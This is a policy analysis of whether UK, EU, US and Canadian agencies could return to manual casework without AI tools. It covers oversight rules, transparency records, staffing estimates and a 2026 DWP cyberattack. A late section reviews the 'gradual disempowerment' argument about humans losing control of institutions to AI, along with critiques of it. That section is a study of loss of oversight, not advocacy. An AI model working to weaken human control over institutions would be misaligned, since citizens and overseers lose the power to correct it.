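The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rule on competence. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" could include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time, so an agency with one well-trained overseer for 10,000 cases might still claim that it complied.

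These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as benefits and asylum.

Even then, some casework tools may be exempt. The Act treats AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits or helps officials examine asylum claims as high-risk. It exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment, provided they do not materially influence the decision. The Act's preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow task. An EU agency could therefore argue that a tool like the one DWP uses to label letters is exempt. It might also argue that an interview summary only prepares for an assessment. The Home Office and its critics disagree about whether such summaries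 influence the decision.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019 and since revised, has a broader definition. It covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a tool is covered even if an official signs the decision. Departments grade each system's likely impact from level I to level IV. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision and staff must complete training on the system.

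The higher levels also require contingency plans or backup systems in case the tool is unavailable. Of the rules covered here, this one comes closest to requiring manual capacity. But a department could satisfy much of it with a second computer system, and a plan to return to paper depends on how many people can still do the work.

### What departments publish about their tools

Published records might show whether agencies do more than the rules require. Under the UK Government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), central departments and many of their agencies must publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly.

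Under the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), whether a program needs a record can depend on how it is used. A program that turns images into text for an archive is probably out of scope. The same program might need a record if it reads handwritten application forms, because misreading some people's handwriting could affect their chances.

Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (May 2025) reported 36 records published over the preceding months, 26 of them from central government. The UK Government's *Algorithmic transparency records* has grown since, but most entries, such as a mortgage calculator and a tool that predicts tides, have little to do with casework.

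Six of the records cover tools that sort, read or answer letters and messages from the public. Two are DWP's letter scanner and its journal message tool. The other four are:

- DWP's *CMG Return Letters processing*, which reads the address and reference number on undelivered child maintenance letters.
- FCDO's *Correspondence Triage*, which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office uses to sort about 30,500 emails a month.
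- DfE's *Correspondence Drafter*, a Department for Education pilot that drafts replies from briefing documents.
- The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, a pilot with 30 users that drafts letters about criminal cases.

The US entries in the table come from the inspector general's review of VA's clinical tools, because VA's inventory has no comparable account. These tools draft the kind of record that casework relies on, but they are not casework tools.

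| Tool | Who checks | Training stated | Does the old process continue? | Staff needed without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWP letter scanner | Analytics team, then benefit staff | "N/A" | Yes, alongside the tool | Not stated |
| DWP journal messages | Case managers | How to respond to a risk of harm | The tool replaced manual flagging, but staff still review all messages | Not stated |
| DWP returned letters | A person, if the tool can't extract the address | "N/A" | Described only as the previous process | Not stated |
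| FCDO email triage | The team member assigned to the email | How to use the tool and fix problems | Staff may return to it if the tool is offline | Not stated |
| DfE reply drafts (pilot) | The member of staff who requests the draft | Planned guidance on the tool's uses and limits | Staff can return to it | Not stated |
| Crown Prosecution Service drafts (pilot) | Staff who review and approve letters | Guide to the tool and each person's role | Described only as the previous process | Not stated |
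| VA Ambient AI Scribe | Human oversight required, role not named | Required, content not given | Not stated | Not stated |
| VA chat tools | Each user | General training and tip sheets | Not stated | Not stated |

All six UK records describe a human check. But for returned letters, a person looks only when the tool fails to extract an address. If it extracts the wrong address, nobody reviews the result, and DWP lists this as a risk.

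Four of the six records describe training, mostly in how to operate the tool, and the other two enter "N/A". Only the journal message record describes training in the subject itself, and none mentions a test of whether staff notice the tool's errors. Such a test would be useful at the FCDO, where the model that decides how to handle an email was right only about 60% of the time, up from about 34% for the previous model. The FCDO lets staff overwrite the tool's labels but does not publish how often they do.

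Of the six records, one confirms that the old process continues alongside the tool, and two confirm that staff can go back to it. In a fourth, the tool replaced manual flagging. The other two describe how staff used to work, but not whether they could still work that way.

None of the six gives the number of staff needed without the tool, although two allow a rough estimate. The Department for Education expects its tool to handle 800 queries a month, each of which used to take about 30 minutes. That is 400 hours a month, or about three full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year each. DWP receives about 5,000 returned letters a month, and from its figures each appears to take 20 to 25 minutes by hand, so handling them all manually would take 12 to 16 people. The FCDO presumably has an estimate too, because it calculated the expected saving compared with human sorting, but the record does not include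 it.

The education department expects drafting time to fall from 30 minutes to one, and it requires staff to review every draft for mistakes. The briefing documents behind the drafts run from 20 to 200 pages each. One minute is too short to find the relevant passage, so either the estimate leaves out the review or the review will be superficial. If each review took five minutes, the 800 monthly replies would take about 80 hours instead of 13, which would still be a large saving and a more credible estimate.

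A missing answer in a record proves little about the department. The form has fields for human review, training and the previous process, but none for staffing, which may be the only reason that none of the six records mentions it. A department could have a detailed continuity plan that it doesn't publish. Departments may also redact sensitive fields. An "N/A" under training is just as ambiguous. The guidance estimates that a record takes three to five hours to write once the information is at hand, which leaves little time for detail.

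A full answer also does not prove that the check works. The Crown Prosecution Service's record describes several layers of review, regular audits and comprehensive training, which is more than any other record in the table. The service publishes no figure for how many errors those layers catch, but the tool had processed only 230 requests when the record was written, so there was little to measure yet.

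A missing record is harder to interpret than an incomplete one, because departments may keep a record internal before they deploy a tool, or withhold it altogether in unusual cases. As of June 2026, according to Open Rights Group, neither of the Home Office's asylum tools had a published record. Every asylum caseworker had been using the policy search tool for almost a year by then, so early development can't explain why its record was missing. The Home Office also refused to disclose the instruction that tells the model how to summarise an interview. With it, an outside expert could at least see which facts the department had told the model to keep.

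## Whether an agency could go back to working without the tool

An agency planning for the loss of a tool, as Canada requires for higher-impact systems, first has to decide what counts as a return to manual work. Here it means handling the present caseload without the tool, to the same standard as before the tool was adopted. An agency that switches off its tool falls short of this if it handles only urgent cases, or if it clears every case but makes twice as many mistakes.

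Agencies did not always do casework well before they had the tool. Ho and colleagues report that nearly half of US food assistance denials in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice, and argue that state agencies face more cases than they can handle on paper. Dropping the tool would return some offices to a service that was already failing, so replacing it with a better one might make more sense.

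Going back to working without the tool would be expensive and slow if the agency had to hire and train people and pay overtime while claimants waited. It would be impossible, whatever the budget, if nobody was left who knew the rules well enough to train recruits or judge their decisions. A permanent loss of the service is unlikely in benefits or immigration, because the laws, manuals and closed files would survive and new staff could learn the work from them. But that could take years, and for claimants with no income, waiting that long would be hardly better than the service never returning.

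### How many people the work would need

To replace a tool at one step of casework, an agency needs

$$N = \frac{V \times m}{60 \times h}$$

people at work each day. Here $V$ is the number of items that arrive in a day, $m$ is the number of minutes a person needs for each, and $h$ is the number of productive hours in a working day.

DWP's letter scanner processes about 25,000 items a day. If staff needed three minutes to read each letter and send it to the right desk, a day's post would take 1,250 hours, or about 208 people working six productive hours each. That is about 0.2% of the department's workforce, which Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident* puts at 96,890 in 2025.

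The figure of 208 staff assumes that each letter takes three minutes. At one minute a letter DWP would need 69 people, and at ten minutes it would need 694. If 15% of staff were away at any time, DWP would need about 245 on the payroll to have 208 at work. But staff already open the flagged letters and forward the rest, so some of the 1,250 hours is work they do today. A recruit could probably learn to sort post in weeks, whereas a US disability examiner typically needs two years to learn to handle a varied workload.

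Replacing the Home Office's asylum summariser would also take few people. At the pilot's saving of 23 minutes a case, 10,000 interviews would take about 3,800 more hours without it, which is a year's work for two or three people. The figure may be higher if caseworkers rely on summaries more in live use than they did in the pilot. Even if they had stopped reading the transcripts altogether, reading 10,000 of them at 72 minutes each would take seven or eight people a year. The harder problem would be that caseworkers who joined after the launch might not be able to read a 50-page transcript well without a summary.

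### What makes the return more expensive

Going back is easiest while the old process is still running. DWP says the old process still runs alongside its letter scanner, and staff at the Foreign Office and the Department for Education can return to their earlier ways of handling correspondence. DWP's journal tool has replaced manual flagging, although case managers still review every message. VA has kept the manual process only for the survivors' claims that its software can't grant.

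Going back gets harder when people who know the old process leave, whatever the reason. Social Security, VA and the Home Office have all lost many caseworkers, though budget policy and ordinary turnover explain these losses at least as well as AI does. Britain's tax authority says its digital assistant freed 400 staff for other work. They could in principle return to their old work, as long as they stay at the agency and remember how to do it. The large Dutch staff cuts are still only planned.

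**Caseload growth caused by a tool's speed** is harder to document, because an agency under pressure raises its targets with or without a tool. VA processed a record number of claims in fiscal 2026 with fewer processors. If it lost its evidence-gathering tool, it would still have to handle that volume, and veterans would still expect waits as short as they are now. The Home Office raised its caseworkers' productivity targets in July 2025, the same month its policy search tool reached all of them, but nothing published links the two decisions. Colorado's tool saved almost no time, so it did not allow a larger caseload.

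An agency may also rewrite its procedures around the tool's output. VA has come closest to this with death claims, where it dropped its requirement for a full written explanation, which its software had been leaving out. VA may have had other reasons, and a shorter explanation would also save time for staff working by hand. The Home Office has not formally made such a change, and its caseworkers must still read all the evidence. If it dropped that rule, returning to manual work would mean retraining caseworkers to read all the evidence as well as removing the tool.

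The biggest obstacle to going back is losing any independent measure of quality, because an agency that doesn't know how accurate it used to be can't tell when it has recovered. Wisconsin's unemployment agency tested its model's accuracy only before launch. DWP has not published what share of urgent letters its scanner flags, or how many urgent letters staff found before DWP had the scanner. VA still has an independent measure because its inspector general audits claims. The Home Office still samples some asylum decisions and has the pilot's small group of unaided cases for comparison.

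An agency can go through several of these changes and still easily go back to working without the tool if the tool handles few cases. VA's software granted about 8,100 death claims in the year the inspector general reviewed. If each took three hours to decide by hand, the work would require about 15 of VA's more than 13,000 claims staff.

### Tools that agencies have stopped using

Agencies have dropped AI tools, but mostly before anyone depended on them. DWP abandoned Aigent and A-cubed as prototypes, and VA paused its plan for software that would propose disability ratings. They lost the money already spent on development, but staff carried on with their usual work. In the Home Office's pilot, specialists rejected 9% of the summaries, and caseworkers went back to handling those claims in the usual way. They could do this easily because they had worked without summaries only months earlier.

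The end of Australia's Robodebt scheme is weak evidence that an agency could go back to working without a tool, even though the scheme ran for about three years at full scale. It produced debt notices that no welfare recipient had asked for, so when the government stopped sending them, it had past debts to put right but no queue of people waiting for new notices. An agency that withdrew a tool from disability claims would still have claims to process. We can therefore infer little from the easy withdrawals about what would happen if VA switched off its evidence tool after several years, when many processors had never assembled a file alone.

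### How quickly an agency can hire

The COVID-19 pandemic tested how quickly agencies can add caseworkers, although the cause was a surge in claims, not the loss of a tool. One state, presumably Minnesota (Ho and colleagues cite its workforce report), estimated that it needed at least three times its staff. Its staffing grew by 42% from 2020 to 2021, leaving it with less than half the people it thought it needed. Nationally, over a third of applicants waited more than a month for benefits during much of 2020.

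That growth rate gives a rough idea of how long it would take to replace a tool. Suppose the imaginary agency from earlier, with 1,000 caseworkers and 500,000 claims a year, adopts a tool and cuts as many posts as the tool makes unnecessary. If the tool then fails for a month, staff can decide only part of the caseload by hand, and they clear the rest in overtime once it is back. If the agency has to give up the tool for good, it must refill those posts.

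| Staff time the tool saves | Caseworkers left | Share of claims they can decide by hand | Overtime per person after a month's outage | Caseworkers to hire if the tool goes for good | Time to hire them at 42% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 80% | 27 hours | 200 | 8 months |
| 45% | 550 | 55% | 60 hours | 450 | 20 months |
| Two-thirds | 333 | 33% | 89 hours | 667 | 38 months |

The overtime column shows the hours each person would have to work to make up for the time the tool would have saved them during the outage. At the 25 hours of overtime a month that VA recently required, staff could clear the backlog in the first row in about a month and the one in the last row in three or four months. Even an agency that has cut its staff deeply could manage a short outage, though it would be unpleasant. Permanent withdrawal is much worse, and the gap between the two grows with the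 share of work that the tool does.

All these figures are optimistic because they assume that remaining staff have kept their skills and that recruits are productive from the first day. VA's accuracy fell during its last hiring surge, and many of the Home Office's new asylum caseworkers left within a year. Training also takes time from experienced staff, who are the hardest to spare and would be scarcest where cuts had been deepest.

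The 42% comes from one state in an emergency, so another agency might do better or worse. Mass unemployment probably made applicants easier to find, but lockdowns probably made new staff harder to train. The second and third rows also assume that the agency could keep up the same pace for more than a year, but the pandemic figure covers only one year.

### The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions

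On the evening of Thursday 26 November 2026, DWP detected an attempt to gain access to its systems and took its online services offline as a precaution. Cybernews' *UK government’s benefits system taken offline after cyber incident* reports that nobody could make a new claim for Universal Credit or Personal Independence Payment the next day. The Universal Credit platform came back the following Wednesday. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reports that the State Pension and child maintenance platforms had returned about a week after the shutdown, with the recovery still under way.

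Regular payments continued, but this is limited evidence that staff could do the work manually. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack on Work and Pensions* reports that DWP makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth some £1.3 billion. Some claimants reported missing money, but the department saw no sign that the attack was the cause. IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack* reports that the work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, said payments were cleared several days in advance. By Monday the department had also restored its internal systems, and only outside access was still off. Staff therefore never had to pay millions of people without computers.

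The department moved 600 staff to its phone lines, according to UA.News' *UK Department for Work and Pensions deploys 600 staff after cyberattack*. It found them within four days, which suggests that it could also find 208 people to sort letters for a week or two. But the department serves roughly 20 million claimants and customers. If each of the 600 answered calls for six hours a day at ten minutes a call, they could speak to about 21,600 people a day, or one customer in 900.

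The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) coped largely by reducing demand. In *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, it asked people to phone only if their problem was urgent. It promised to backdate new claims where appropriate and not to sanction anyone who missed an appointment because of the attack. These measures were sensible, but they postponed much of the work instead of moving it to paper. Backdating eventually gives a new claimant the full amount, but it doesn't help with rent due that week. The department did have a manual substitute for one step. When Universal Credit came back but the online identity check was still down, new claimants could prove their identity by phone or at a Jobcentre.

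The episode tested DWP's dependence on digital systems, not on AI. Claimants could not write in their online journals from Friday to Tuesday, so the department's urgent message tool had nothing to process. At the usual 2 million messages a month, about 330,000 would have arrived in those five days. Even case managers able to spot every urgent message by hand would have had none to check. If only the tool had failed, the messages would still have arrived, but without the urgent ones marked.

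AI is relevant to this attack mainly because the attackers may have used it. Prime minister Andy Burnham said that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools, although IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that this is not a completed forensic finding. Burnham ordered an expert review of DWP's resilience, which could produce better evidence about manual capacity if the reviewers ask how long staff can work without each of the department's systems. On 3 December, the department told an MP in a written answer on UK Parliament's website that it had not estimated the cost of the incident.

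### The argument about gradual disempowerment

Some AI researchers think this kind of dependence could spread from single agencies to the whole state. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over society without any sudden takeover by machines. They reason that institutions serve people partly because of explicit controls, namely voting and consumer choice, and partly because of an implicit one, which is that economies, cultures and governments have always needed people to do the work.

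For the state, the argument runs as follows:

1. A government depends on its citizens' participation, including their labour, and this gives it a reason to look after them.
2. AI makes administration more efficient, so each government has an incentive to replace people with it.
3. As it replaces them, the government needs its citizens less, and their power to influence it shrinks.
4. Changes in the economy and culture reinforce this, until people can no longer reverse it.

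No single step requires a malicious AI or a minister who wants to weaken the public. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment" in human skills, where people and firms stop investing in abilities they expect AI to replace. They were not writing about public agencies, but the US Social Security Administration did something similar when it almost stopped hiring before it had any technology to do the work.

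A department that needs thousands of caseworkers to refuse claims must find thousands who are willing to do it, and some will object, strike or tell a journalist. But this check is easy to overrate, since many of Robodebt's human reviewers processed the notices anyway. If staff can protect claimants only when they have the time and backing to do so, an agency can lose much of that protection without replacing anyone.

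Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat society as too passive because they describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. They leave out conflict, institutions and organised resistance, which can slow or reverse a trend. The history of casework partly supports him. Congress adopted a merit staffing rule in 1939 in response to political appointments in US benefit offices. In Britain, campaigners have obtained a legal opinion against the asylum tools, the information regulator has ordered DWP to name its AI tools, and a civil service union has prepared a strike ballot over job cuts.

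Jedlička's historical cases, which he calls mainly heuristic, show that trends can turn, but not that this one will. He also describes how sunk costs, routines and coordination lock organisations into a choice, even one that was not technically the best, which can make it hard to go back. Before the Civil War, US railways used more than 20 incompatible track widths, and the Union's victory did much to settle which one became standard. An agency's software contract, staff training and letter templates could tie it to an AI tool in a similar way, though replacing them is far easier than re-laying railway track.

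Another objection, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique labelled "very rough", is that the convincing versions of the argument either need AI that does not do what its developers want or end with power in the hands of a few people. In casework, the second is easier to imagine. Hundreds of caseworkers reading transcripts each judge which facts matter, but if they all start from one model's summaries, whoever writes the model's instruction makes much of that judgment for them. The Home Office has refused to disclose its instruction.

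An agency's dependence on a tool is also a much smaller problem than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. A department could be unable to return to manual work while elected ministers still controlled it and could change the tool, the supplier or the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue about where incentives lead, but they don't measure how many officials a state needs to stay responsive to its citizens. Their argument is a reason to watch these incentives across government, but it doesn't show that any department has passed a point of no return.

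### Is spare manual capacity a waste of money?

A finance ministry has a strong case against paying caseworkers whom a tool has made unnecessary. If the imaginary agency kept its 200 surplus caseworkers to cover a tool failure of one month every ten years, it would pay for 2,000 person-years of work each decade and need about 17. The same money could shorten the queue for current claimants. Agencies also use tools as a backup when they are short of staff. Wisconsin's unemployment office used a machine-learning model to clear its pandemic backlog in about a month, faster than it could have hired and trained staff.

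Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They note that limiting the use of AI gives up some of its value, and they describe most such limits as "stopgaps". A manual reserve is a limit of this kind. It costs money every year, and the longer the tool works well, the harder the reserve becomes to defend.

Much of the objection disappears if the reserve staff have regular work. If the agency with 800 caseworkers decided one claim in ten by hand, it would need 820. With those 20 extra posts, it could keep all its caseworkers in practice, compare unaided decisions with the tool's, and teach recruits the whole job. During an outage, the 820 could decide 82% of the claims by hand, and the agency would make up the rest later. If it had to abandon the tool for good, it would still be 180 people short, but its staff could train the new recruits.

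How much reserve is worth paying for also depends on how often systems will fail. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. According to ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio said after the DWP attack that organisations switch services off temporarily to stop an attack getting worse, and that people "will have to get used to that". Illumio sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the warning. But if Dearing is right, one outage in ten years is too low an estimate.

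For outages that affect only the AI tool, a second supplier's model would be cheaper than extra caseworkers. It would not help if a court prohibited the use of AI for a type of decision, or if an audit found that both models left out the same kind of fact. Agencies would usually see a court case coming and could start hiring before the judgment. After an audit, they might have only weeks to respond, and would have to choose between issuing decisions they knew to be unreliable and letting the backlog grow.
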